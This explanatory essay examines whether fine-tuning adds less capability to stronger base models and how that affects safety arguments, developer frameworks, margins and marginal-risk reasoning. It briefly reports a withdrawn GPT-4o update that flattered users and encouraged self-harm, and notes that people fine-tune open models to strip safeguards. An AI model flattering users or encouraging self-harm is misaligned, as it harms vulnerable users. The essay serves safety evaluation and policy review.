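Results from either of the two 2025 Claude agents would have suggested that fine-tuning added nothing to these models beyond what a good prompt could do. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Rank and colleagues also tested, the gain was only about 3 points. By November 2026 the measured gain was 21 points, although the base models had not changed. Some of that gain surely comes from following instructions and formatting answers, which Rank and colleagues expected to be enough to reach about 30.

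Better agents account for only part of the rise. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in an ordinary coding tool and 39.0 in the new system, so a better way of searching for a training method added about 7 points. Most earlier agents settled on supervised fine-tuning and kept adjusting the details. The new system first searches a library of more than 300 research papers for possible methods, then changes one part of the training at a time to see what helps. On the smallest base model, removing the library lowered the average from 37.8 to 32.5, and removing the one-change rule lowered it to 34.2.

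Human researchers are finding better methods too. People usually fine-tune a model only on examples of the target task. If they add general text, it is to stop the model forgetting other things. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that adding general text can also improve performance on the target task. In experiments on very small models, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to do as well. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, adding general text raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent. The benefit was greatest when the original training data included little target material, as is often the case for specialised skills.

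These advances may also let a person with little expertise get fine-tuning results that once required a professional team, because an AI agent supplies some of the skill included in the budget b. *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes training a model to fine-tune other models. Because methods improve, an estimate of F needs a date as well as a budget. OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b reflects the methods of mid-2025, but anyone who downloaded the weights then can train them with today's methods.

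## Comparing headroom across weaker and stronger base models

Finding F for one base model, even with a generous budget and the latest methods, doesn't tell us whether fine-tuning adds less as base models improve. That takes all four scores: a weaker base A and a stronger base B, before and after the same fine-tuning. Rearranging the condition for shrinking headroom, H(B, b) < H(A, b), gives

F(B, b) − F(A, b) < S(B) − S(A).

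If fine-tuning narrows the gap between a weaker and a stronger base model, the stronger one had less headroom. If the stronger model's lead is unchanged after training, both had the same headroom.

Because the comparison uses four scores, chance errors add up. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a real fall of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Chance can also create an apparent fall. A base model that scores low by chance on the first test looks weaker than it is, which makes its gain look larger than it is.

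### Predicting people's choices

The fullest comparison of this kind comes from psychology. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune 14 open models on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each model reads a description of an experiment and one person's choices so far, then predicts that person's next choice. Oh and Gobet tested the models on people left out of the training data. Their main comparison uses eight of the models, five sizes of Qwen3 and three of Llama 3.

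They scored predictions in nats, which measure surprise as bits do but use natural logarithms. If a model gives a person's actual choice a probability p, its loss is −ln p nats. An even guess between two options has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and a confident correct prediction has a loss close to zero. Lower loss is better, so the gain from fine-tuning is the loss before minus the loss after.

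| Base model | Loss before | Loss after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.731 | 0.528 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.647 | 0.509 | 0.138 |
| Llama 1B | 0.832 | 0.537 | 0.295 |
| Llama 8B | 0.671 | 0.513 | 0.158 |

The gain from fine-tuning was about a third smaller for the largest Qwen3 model than for the smallest, and almost half smaller for the largest Llama model than for the smallest. In terms of probability, Qwen3 0.6B typically gave the person's actual choice a 48 percent chance before training and 59 percent after. Qwen3 14B went from 52 to 60 percent, so fine-tuning removed most of its lead over the smaller model.

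All eight trained models finished within 0.028 nats of one another, probably because people are only partly predictable. Centaur, an earlier model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data, scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet reran it, which is in the same range. They say this looks like a ceiling, but caution that the limit might come from the training method rather than human behaviour.

Some of the shrinkage comes from poor starting scores. In one experiment with two options, Llama 1B had a loss of 1.55 nats before training, more than twice the loss from guessing. Guessing requires no change to a model's weights, so the fair starting loss there is at most 0.69 nats. If we cap every starting loss at the guessing loss, the Llama gain falls by about 0.09 nats instead of 0.137, and the Qwen3 gain falls by about 0.06 instead of 0.065. Headroom still shrinks in both families, but about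 a third of the effect in Llama was a measurement problem.

The size of the adapter, the set of weights that LoRA adds and trains, also matters. It is controlled by a setting called the rank, which is 16 for all the scores in the table. At rank 64, Qwen3 0.6B reached a loss of 0.513, slightly better than Qwen3 14B at rank 4 (0.516). To match Centaur, the 0.6B model needed rank 32, and at rank 4 a model needed 8 billion parameters. If the rank varied between models, a study could not separate the effect of a stronger base from the effect of a larger adapter.

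Even at the same rank, the models were trained on equal amounts of data but not for equal computing time. Training took 4 hours for Qwen3 0.6B and 39 hours for Qwen3 14B on the same kind of processor. With equal computing time, the small model could have used a larger adapter or trained on the data again, and headroom would then probably have fallen faster with size.

### Familiar and new experiments

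Oh and Gobet also tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The gain from fine-tuning was smaller and fell less with model size, from about 0.11 to 0.08 nats for Qwen3 and from about 0.12 to 0.09 for Llama. The losses of the eight fine-tuned models were no longer close together, ranging from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

The next table gives the advantage of a model ten times larger, before and after fine-tuning, according to the trend lines that they fitted.

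| | Before | After | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 | 77% |
| Llama, familiar experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 | 85% |
| Qwen3, new experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 | 12% |
| Llama, new experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 | 16% |

A small model could nearly catch up with a large one on familiar experiments, but mostly not on new ones. The new experiments may be the better guide to misuse, since an attacker rarely has training examples of exactly what they want to do.

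Headroom did not shrink on some tasks, which is also not visible in the averages. In one experiment, people chose among 30 options whose payoffs depended on their position, and fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.60 nats for both the smallest and the largest Qwen3 model. In another, people typed in probability estimates, and the gain from fine-tuning rose with model size, from 0.49 to 0.94 nats for Qwen3 and from 1.08 to 1.59 for Llama. The averages exclude this second task because there was no published psychological model to compare with.

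### Code, customer questions and school maths

Headroom shrank more in a study of computer code. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, trained models to speed up programs by rewriting them in ways that a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, would miss. They measured how often a model produced a correct program containing the intended rewrite. Fine-tuning raised this rate from 29 to 96 percent for a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 68 to 95 percent for the 32-billion version. It raised the rate from 65 to 89 percent for a DeepSeek model, also with 32 billion parameters.

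The trained 1.5B model produced faster programs than the trained 32B Qwen model, with an average speedup of 18.0 times compared with 15.7 for the larger model. However, the training examples covered the same kinds of rewriting as the test, in different variants. The result resembles the one for familiar psychology experiments, and doesn't show that the small model could find a new kind of rewriting on its own.

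Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, trained two Qwen models to choose from lists of options. On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, the 0.6B model improved from 22.2 to 60.5 percent and the 4B model from 69.0 to 75.2. On WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense, the 0.6B model stayed at 53.6 percent, while the 4B model rose from 66.2 to 70.2. So the stronger base had less headroom on Banking77 but more on WinoGrande, although the training covered both kinds of task.

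The training method could also change how much headroom a model appeared to have. On a third test, with 231 questions, training all the weights raised the 0.6B model's score by 1.3 points and lowered the 4B model's by 1.3. LoRA raised their scores by 4.3 and 2.6 points, respectively. A team that had tried only training all the weights might have concluded that the stronger model had no headroom left.

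A base model can also become stronger through more training, without growing in size. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its original training. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 maths examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

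Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives that change. Lin and colleagues also took the change from one checkpoint and added it to another, without further training. The right-hand column gives the best gain from adding a change this way.

| Checkpoint | Before | After its own fine-tuning | Gain | Best gain from a borrowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
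| 1 (earliest) | 13.2 | 45.1 | 31.9 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 31.3 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 60.4 | 36.0 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| 5 (final) | 65.5 | 75.5 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

They concluded that stronger models make better use of borrowed fine-tuning. This can be true even if headroom shrinks, because the computing budgets differ. Between the first and last checkpoints, the gain from full training fell by about two thirds, while the gain from a borrowed change, which takes almost no computing power, doubled. For the final checkpoint, borrowing worked slightly better than direct fine-tuning.

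The shortcut depends on the models being closely related. When the team took the fine-tuning change from checkpoint 2 and added it to the final checkpoint, the final checkpoint's score fell from 65.5 to 17.3. But where the shortcut works, a person with few resources can reuse someone else's fine-tuning on a newer version of a model.

### Gains across tasks and gains across models

A study of satellite and aerial images seems to offer further evidence of shrinking headroom. In *More with Less*, Ailuro, Markov and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train InternVL3.5, a general model that takes images as well as text. Across seven kinds of task, training tended to help less where the model was already good, with a correlation of −0.71 between starting score and gain. With only seven kinds of task, a correlation at least that strong would arise about 9 percent of the time even if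 there were no real relationship (p = 0.088).

But this correlation is across different tasks, whereas the claim about shrinking headroom is about different base models on the same task. A model could gain most on its worst tasks even if every stronger base gained just as much on them. The tasks with low starting scores also tended to have more varied training data, which may explain part of the pattern.

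Ailuro and colleagues compared base models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and their result suggested the opposite. The smaller model gained slightly less (p = 0.052), mainly because it did poorly at locating objects and at questions about very detailed images. On one test of locating objects, it rose from 0 to only 3.3 percent after 3,000 training steps. The larger model rose from 5.4 to 40.9 percent, though after 5,000 steps.

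### Points, errors and odds

Whether headroom shrinks can also depend on how researchers express the gain. Suppose fine-tuning raises a weaker base model's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent and a stronger one's from 90 to 96 percent. The stronger model gains less in percentage points, 6 compared with 20. But it gains more when measured by the share of errors removed. Its errors fall from 10 to 4 per 100 questions, a 60 percent reduction, while the weaker model's fall from 40 to 20, a 50 percent reduction.

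A third measure uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The weaker model's odds rose from 1.5 to 4 and the stronger model's from 9 to 24. Both increased by a factor of 2.67, which is a rise of 0.98 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), so headroom stayed the same by this measure.

The choice of measure makes less difference to the actual results.

| Test and base model | Points gained | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
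|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, weaker base | 20 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Invented example, stronger base | 6 | 60% | 0.98 |
| School maths, OLMo 2 checkpoint 1 | 31.9 | 37% | 1.69 |
| School maths, OLMo 2 checkpoint 3 | 36.0 | 48% | 1.55 |
| School maths, OLMo 2 checkpoint 5 | 10.0 | 29% | 0.48 |
| Code rewriting, Qwen 1.5B | 67 | 94% | 4.07 |
| Code rewriting, Qwen 32B | 27 | 84% | 2.19 |
| Banking77, Qwen 0.6B | 38.3 | 49% | 1.68 |
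| Banking77, Qwen 4B | 6.2 | 20% | 0.31 |

All three measures of the gain fall between the weakest and strongest base models on each real test, so the shrinkage there isn't an artifact of measuring in points. Between the first and third OLMo checkpoints, however, the gain rises in points and in errors removed but falls slightly in log-odds.

Points are the natural measure for an inability argument because the threshold is a score on the same test. But the test has to resemble the real task, and many real tasks take a series of steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently. If the percentages in the invented example are success rates for a single step, fine-tuning raises the weaker model's chance of completing the attack from 0.6 to 11 percent and the stronger model's from 35 to 66 percent. The stronger model therefore gains about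 three times as much on the whole attack, even though it gains only 6 points per step and the weaker model gains 20.

### Ceilings and floors

On a test with a maximum of 100, headroom can't exceed 100 − S, where S is the base model's score, so it must shrink as base models approach full marks, however much fine-tuning could add to their underlying ability. The trained code models all finished between 89 and 96 percent, so the differences in their gains mostly reflect their starting scores. On a harder test, the trained 32B model might have scored well above the trained 1.5B model.

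A ceiling can also lie below the maximum score, as it seems to when models predict human choices. Errors in the answer key also lower the ceiling. In the study of aerial images, the general model already scored 0.88 out of 1 on one captioning test, and training did not raise that score. The model may have had nothing left to learn, or the scoring method may be unable to give a better caption a higher score.

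A very weak model, by contrast, may be unable to learn the task at all. The 0.6B model scored only a little above guessing on WinoGrande, and it did not benefit from the same training that helped the 4B model.

Together, these limits mean that headroom on a fixed test can rise and then fall as base models get stronger. If fine-tuning always added 0.98 to the log-odds, a base model that starts at 1 percent would gain less than 2 points, one at 38 percent would gain 24, and one at 90 percent would gain 6. The OLMo checkpoints roughly fit this pattern, with the largest gain in the middle.

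Most studies that find shrinking headroom used tests on which the stronger base already did fairly well. On the most dangerous tasks, models may still score near zero. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, every model tested alongside gpt-oss-120b scored zero without hints. For tasks like these, headroom could grow for several generations of base models before it starts to shrink. To detect this, testers need tasks of widely varying difficulty, including some that the weaker bases can partly do and some that the stronger ones can't yet finish.

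### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how a model's loss falls as its size or training data grows. They usually combine a power law with a minimum loss. For a model with N parameters and a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, we can write

loss before = E₀ + A / N^α

loss after = E₁ + B / N^β

and subtract one from the other:

H(N) = (E₀ − E₁) + A / N^α − B / N^β.

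E₀ and E₁ are the losses that would remain however large the model became. The other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from their results. Headroom shrinks with size as long as extra size helps the base model more than the fine-tuned one. It approaches E₀ − E₁, which need not be zero. This is the part of the gain that no increase in size can replace, and it should be large when the fine-tuning data contains something the original training did not, such as the private judgements of Bridgewater's investors.

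The Llama results are more consistent with a curve of this kind than with a straight line. Extending the trend lines that Oh and Gobet fitted gives a gain of only about 0.02 nats at 70 billion parameters. The scores they list for the 70B Llama model and for Centaur, its fine-tuned version, imply a gain of about 0.12 nats. The comparison is rough because Centaur used a smaller adapter and the starting scores come from an earlier study. Still, the gain seems to have fallen much more slowly from 8 to 70 billion parameters than from 1 to 8 billion.

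Another common formula combines the size of the model with D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

loss after = E + C / (N^α × D^β).

According to this formula, each doubling of the data removes the same share, 1 − 2^(−β), of the loss above the minimum at every model size. A larger base model has less of that loss to remove, so the formula predicts that the same extra data lowers its loss by fewer nats.

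As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the data for Qwen3 14B, the loss fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008 nats. Each improvement was roughly four fifths of the one before. If that continued, all further doublings together would lower the loss by only about another 0.03 nats. Subtracting these four improvements from the total gain leaves about two thirds of it, which came from the first sixteenth of the data.

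This forecast covers only the effect of adding more people to the same experiments. The researchers shrank the dataset by removing participants and kept all 160 experiments, so they did not measure what new kinds of experiment would add. The formulas also predict loss, and a small change in loss can mean a large change in success on a task with many steps.

### Why sizes are not generations

People who say that fine-tuning adds less and less usually mean with each new generation of models, but most of the evidence compares different sizes within one generation. The sizes in a family such as Qwen3 generally share much of their training recipe, while a new generation may also bring new training data, better methods, the ability to read longer texts and more practice on test-like questions.

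These differences can distort a comparison. Two of the model families Oh and Gobet trained span more than one generation. In the OLMo family, the older and smaller model could not read long sessions in full and lost 39.6 percent of the choices, while the newer and larger one lost 2.5 percent. Oh and Gobet therefore focused on Qwen3 and Llama. Li and Wagle's comparison has the same problem, because their 4B model is from a later generation than their 0.6B one.

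The OLMo 2 checkpoints are closer to a sequence of generations, since the size stayed the same and only the training continued. The model's maths score nearly doubled during general training on web text, from 13.2 to 24.4, but headroom did not shrink. It fell sharply only after the developers switched to a mixture with more material on maths and science. This is one model on one test, but it suggests that headroom shrinks when the original training has already covered the same material as the fine-tuning. Conversely, developers who filter dangerous material out of the original training data keep S low, but may leave more for fine-tuning to add.

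Fine-tuning methods also change between generations, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that the newer base had more headroom. Meta released base and fine-tuned versions of both Llama 3.0 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of harder maths problems, fine-tuning raised the older base's score from 17.3 to 28.8, a gain of 11.5 points, and the newer one's from 19.3 to 50.3, a gain of 31.0. But when Lin and colleagues added the newer model's fine-tuning to the older base, its score rose to 44.7, a gain of 27.4 points. The older base therefore already had most of that headroom, which Meta's first round of fine-tuning had not used.

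If b is the budget and method of the earlier period and b′ that of the later one, we can split the change over time into two parts:

H(B, b′) − H(A, b) = [H(B, b′) − H(B, b)] + [H(B, b) − H(A, b)].

The first bracket is the effect of a better method or a larger budget on the new base, and it can't be negative if everything available earlier is still available. The second is the effect of changing the base, which the studies of several base models try to measure. The total can be positive even if the second is negative. Harvey's legal models may be an example. Fine-tuning added 4 points to Kimi K2.6 and about 9 to its successor, Kimi K3, but the second training run was far more intensive, so the two gains don't show which base had more headroom. Kimi K2.6 also has about a trillion parameters, while the largest base in the controlled comparisons above has 32 billion, so headroom may not shrink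 at the same rate for the strongest open models.

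## Using the result in a safety argument

If outsiders can change a model's weights, an inability argument holds only when

S(M) + H(M, b) < T

for the budget b of the people the developer is worried about. The left side is simply F(M, b), the fine-tuned capability. Writing it as a sum makes it easier to see why shrinking headroom can give false comfort: the sum still rises if S grows faster than H shrinks.

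### A worked example

Take a test with a danger threshold of 80, and two base models from different years.

| | Old base | New base |
|---|---|---|
| Score untouched, S | 40 | 70 |
| Score after fine-tuning, F | 60 | 85 |
| Headroom, H | 20 | 15 |
| Room below the threshold before fine-tuning, T − S | 40 | 10 |
| Result after fine-tuning | 20 below the threshold | 5 above it |

Fine-tuning can take the new model past the threshold, which it couldn't do with the old model, because headroom fell by only 5 points while the untuned model's distance from the threshold fell by 30. Fine-tuning has therefore not become less of a worry, even though the new model beats the old specialist by 10 points without it and headroom has shrunk by a quarter.

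In general, moving from base A to base B changes the fine-tuned capability by

F(B, b) − F(A, b) = [S(B) − S(A)] + [H(B, b) − H(A, b)].

Here that is 30 − 5, or 25 points. Fine-tuned capability stays level only if headroom falls by one point for every point S rises. On the school maths test described earlier, headroom fell by about two thirds between the first and last OLMo checkpoints, but the fine-tuned score still rose by 30 points.

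The conclusion can depend on the fine-tuning budget. Suppose only a professional team can add the full 15 points to the new model's score, bringing it to 85, while an amateur with one machine adds 8 and reaches 78. The developer could then truthfully say that an amateur working alone can't reach the threshold. That isn't enough for an open-weight model, because the team could post its 85-point version for the amateur to download. If the developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a hosted service, customers can't share the fine-tuned model in the same way, so it makes more sense to judge each group by its own budget.

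### What a reviewer should ask for

The best evidence is an evaluation of the model after fine-tuning for the dangerous task. The score that testers reach, F̂, may fall short of F, so the developer also needs a margin m:

F̂(M, b) + m < T.

The margin has to cover chance error, any better fine-tuning that the testers missed, and methods that nobody has invented yet. Future methods can take up much of it. On the four small models that Rank and colleagues used, the best result by an AI agent rose by nearly 16 points between March and November 2026. A 10-point allowance set in March would have been too small by November. Those tests covered ordinary skills, so the rise suggests that margins may need to be large, but it is not an estimate for dangerous tasks.

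A developer that skips the fine-tuning and argues from S alone needs an upper estimate of headroom, h, and has to show that S + h is below T. This can work when the model is far from the threshold. If the new base in the example had scored 50, and the developer had assumed the old base's 20 points of headroom, the total would be 70, which is 10 points below T. With the actual score of 70, the total is 90, and the argument correctly fails. The reviewer should ask where h comes from, because headroom on a hard task can grow before it shrinks, so a figure from an older base may be too low.

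Anthropic found such margins hard to justify. Its original testing rules included spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In an October 2024 review, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the resulting error was probably small, but it replaced the fixed numbers with more general requirements. A reviewer should therefore be sceptical of a precise margin given without an explanation.

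The developer should also state its full fine-tuning budget, because "we fine-tuned the model and it stayed below the threshold" could describe an afternoon's work or a million-dollar project.

Anyone can change the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer's staff, customers of any fine-tuning service, and anyone who steals the weights can change them. If the developer doesn't account for thieves when setting the fine-tuning budget in its safety argument, it is relying on its security to prevent theft. That part of its case is a control argument and needs its own evidence.

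Finally, the reviewer should ask when the developer will test again. Good reasons to retest include a better fine-tuning method, a useful new dataset, and any change that lets more people train the model. A developer can act on a bad result only if it still controls the model. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. They contrast it with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw. Retesting an open model can still warn defenders and inform the next release, but the margin set before release has to last as long as the copies are useful.

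### What the safety frameworks and the EU code require

The large AI companies publish frameworks describing which capabilities they consider dangerous and how they test for them. Among those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest rule on fine-tuning. OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers use a version that almost never refuses and the best available agent software. They match their effort to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI also treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound.

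Under the same framework, offering fine-tuning for an existing model or releasing its weights can trigger a new assessment if the change means the earlier one no longer applies. But under a footnote, when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below its High level, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. In the worked example, the new base scores 70, which is below the threshold, so its fine-tuned version, which scores 85, would get no extra scrutiny unless someone already suspected the increase.

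Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The criticism is fair when OpenAI trains a new version and keeps it on its own servers. It applies less to open releases, because the framework calls for fine-tuning them during testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

These rules may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical under the existing framework. OpenAI can therefore no longer make an inability argument about Astra and cyberattacks, and has to rely on safeguards.

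Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing models with suitable agent software, computing power "and other augmentations". Fine-tuning could be one of these, but the framework does not list it. Google DeepMind recognises that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. It builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. It can adjust them if progress is so fast that the margin looks inadequate.

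Google DeepMind can also approve a model that has reached a critical level. Its framework normally recommends strong protection for such a model's weights, but allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The case for such a release would rest on that judgment, so a reviewer should not accept it as an inability argument.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, doesn't require fine-tuned evaluations. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic told testers to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. Anthropic now promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than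 those it has already analysed. For AI that could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers also guard against stolen and modified weights.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to start on August 2, 2026. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced general-purpose models.

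Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before placing such a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, user access or what the model can do in its setting. A company could therefore make opening a fine-tuning service a trigger point. The lighter evaluations need not meet the detailed standards in the code's Appendix 3, so a reviewer should ask which kind of evaluation produced a score. The code also expects signatories to use state-of-the-art methods in many cases. Researchers such as Tse and colleagues already call adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, so a company that skipped it would have trouble describing its assessment as state of the art.

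According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code lets a company skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and comparable benchmark scores are part of the test. This exemption could let differences in what fine-tuning adds go unnoticed, because two models with the same score before fine-tuning can have very different scores after it. For an open-weight model, the comparison should therefore include fine-tuned scores.

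| | Fine-tuning in tests | Margin for error | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Given as an example of what to do before releasing weights | Treats results as a lower bound | When a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach a threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Not listed, but "other augmentations" could include it | Alert thresholds | When a later version is materially more capable and that could undermine the earlier judgement |
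| Anthropic | No specific rule | No fixed margin | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable models |
| EU code | Standards for full evaluations are in Appendix 3 | Risk tiers that each company defines and justifies | At trigger points that each company defines |

A developer could satisfy any of these documents without showing that F̂ + m is below T, so the reviewer has to check that separately.

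### Who can still fine-tune OpenAI's closed models

OpenAI is closing the service through which customers fine-tune its models for themselves. The schedule in OpenAI's own notice has three steps:

| Date | Who loses the ability to start new fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never used the service |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
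| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers of the service |

Customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. For versions based on GPT-4.1, that will happen on January 14, 2027, eight days after the service closes to new training.

The closure reduces the budget b to zero for anyone who had no other way to train these models. They can then get at most S from a closed OpenAI model, minus whatever its safeguards block. The closure doesn't change the model's headroom or the score that OpenAI's own staff or a thief with the weights could reach. A developer can cite the closure as evidence about access, provided the developer also shows that the weights are secure.

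Some other routes to fine-tuning may stay open. OpenAI's notice covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out private arrangements with particular customers. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI models, and in February 2026 it announced in a blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), that existing customers could keep training those two models on its platform. A reviewer should therefore check every company that hosts a model.

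The closure doesn't affect open models such as gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI has no service to switch off. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that researchers have found versions trained for malicious tasks. If the closure affects attackers who want a fine-tuned model, it will probably push them towards open models, where nobody can monitor them.

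Outsiders will also lose a way to measure how much capability fine-tuning can still add. Wang and colleagues could measure what it added to a closed Gemini model because Google sold fine-tuning as a service. After January, independent researchers will need special access to do the same with OpenAI's closed models, so the public may have to rely more on OpenAI's own figures.

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that one reason OpenAI gave was that more advanced models make fine-tuning less necessary. This may well be true for most customers. A business that needs a score of 65 has no reason to fine-tune a model that already scores 70. But its lack of interest shows only that S has risen far enough for its purposes. Someone who needs 80 would still want to know whether fine-tuning can reach that score.

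### When a stronger generalist lowers marginal risk

A generalist overtaking a specialist does have a proper place in a safety argument. It bears on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Let K(b) be the best score that people with budget b can already reach on the dangerous task. A new release then raises their capability only if

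F(M, b) − K(b) > 0.

In the worked example, if the new generalist's weights are already public, K is at least 70, or 85 for people able to fine-tune the model. Publishing the old specialist, which scores 60, would therefore not raise K. But if the old specialist was published first, K was 60 when the developer was deciding whether to release the new generalist, and that release would raise K by up to 25 points. The fact that the generalist overtook the specialist therefore makes releasing the specialist less concerning, but releasing the generalist more so.

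The existence of a stronger model is reassuring about a fine-tuned one only if the same people can use the stronger model for the same task, without stronger safeguards in the way. OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss-120b is a useful test of this argument because OpenAI compared a fine-tuned version of the model with both its closed model o3 and open models from other developers.

People could use o3 only through OpenAI, which could refuse them or close their accounts. OpenAI also plans to shut o3 down on December 11, 2026, while copies of gpt-oss-120b will remain in circulation, so a marginal-risk argument that depended on o3 would stop holding after about 16 months. The open rivals meet the access condition much better because their weights are also permanently available. Some people may still lack the hardware to run them, though. If a new model matches its rivals but runs on much cheaper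 machines, it gives the capability to those people, for whom K was lower.

It is harder to judge whether the models can do the same task, because models with similar average scores can differ on a crucial step. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one open rival came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, but an attacker may be stuck on a step measured by one of the tests where none did.

An attacker may also be able to use different models for different steps. For example, an attack might have two independent steps, with one existing model succeeding at the first 90 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, and another doing the reverse. Either model alone completes the attack 27 percent of the time, but using each for its better step raises that to 81 percent. A new model that succeeds 85 percent of the time at both steps has a far better average than either, but it completes the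 attack only 72 percent of the time and adds nothing to the existing pair. A new model that succeeds 30 percent of the time at one step and 99 percent at the other has a much worse average, but it would raise the attacker's chance to 89 percent. A new model should therefore be compared with the best existing model at each step.

The main reason o3 can't support a marginal-risk argument is that, with OpenAI's filters and monitoring in place, an attacker could not count on getting the full performance it showed in testing. Attackers faced no stronger obstacles with the open rivals than with gpt-oss.

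OpenAI's marginal-risk argument rests on the comparison with rival open models, and it is fairly strong for biology as of August 2025. The comparison with o3 supports the separate argument that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. It would be a mistake to combine the two and argue that gpt-oss was safe to release because a better closed model existed. In general, a closed generalist that overtakes an open specialist does little to reduce the specialist's marginal risk, however large its lead.

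### Rising comparison points and small increments

The usual objection to marginal-risk arguments is that K keeps rising. Each release adds to what people can already do, which makes the next one look harmless. Suppose the best open model scores 67 on the test, the threshold is 80, and reviewers approve any release that adds no more than 5 points. Four releases that add 4 points each would all pass and take the open models from 67 to 83, though nobody would have approved a single release that added 16 points. The releases may also come from different companies, each of which can truthfully say that it added little.

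A small improvement in test scores can also mean a large increase in danger. In a ten-step attack like the one described earlier, if four releases each raised the success rate on each step by 2 percentage points, starting from 90 percent, the chance of completing the attack would rise from about 35 to 82 percent. The last release alone would add 15 percentage points to that chance.

Lee and colleagues also note that developers often argue a system is "no worse than baseline" when the baseline may never have been formally certified as safe. They see this as weaker reasoning, which moves from deduction towards statistical inference. If the available models are already over the threshold, a model that is no worse could be just as dangerous.

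The argument still holds for a single decision. If attackers can already reach 85, refusing to release another open model that reaches 84 will prevent few attacks and may deny defenders and researchers a useful tool. The problem is applying that reasoning repeatedly without tracking the total effect.

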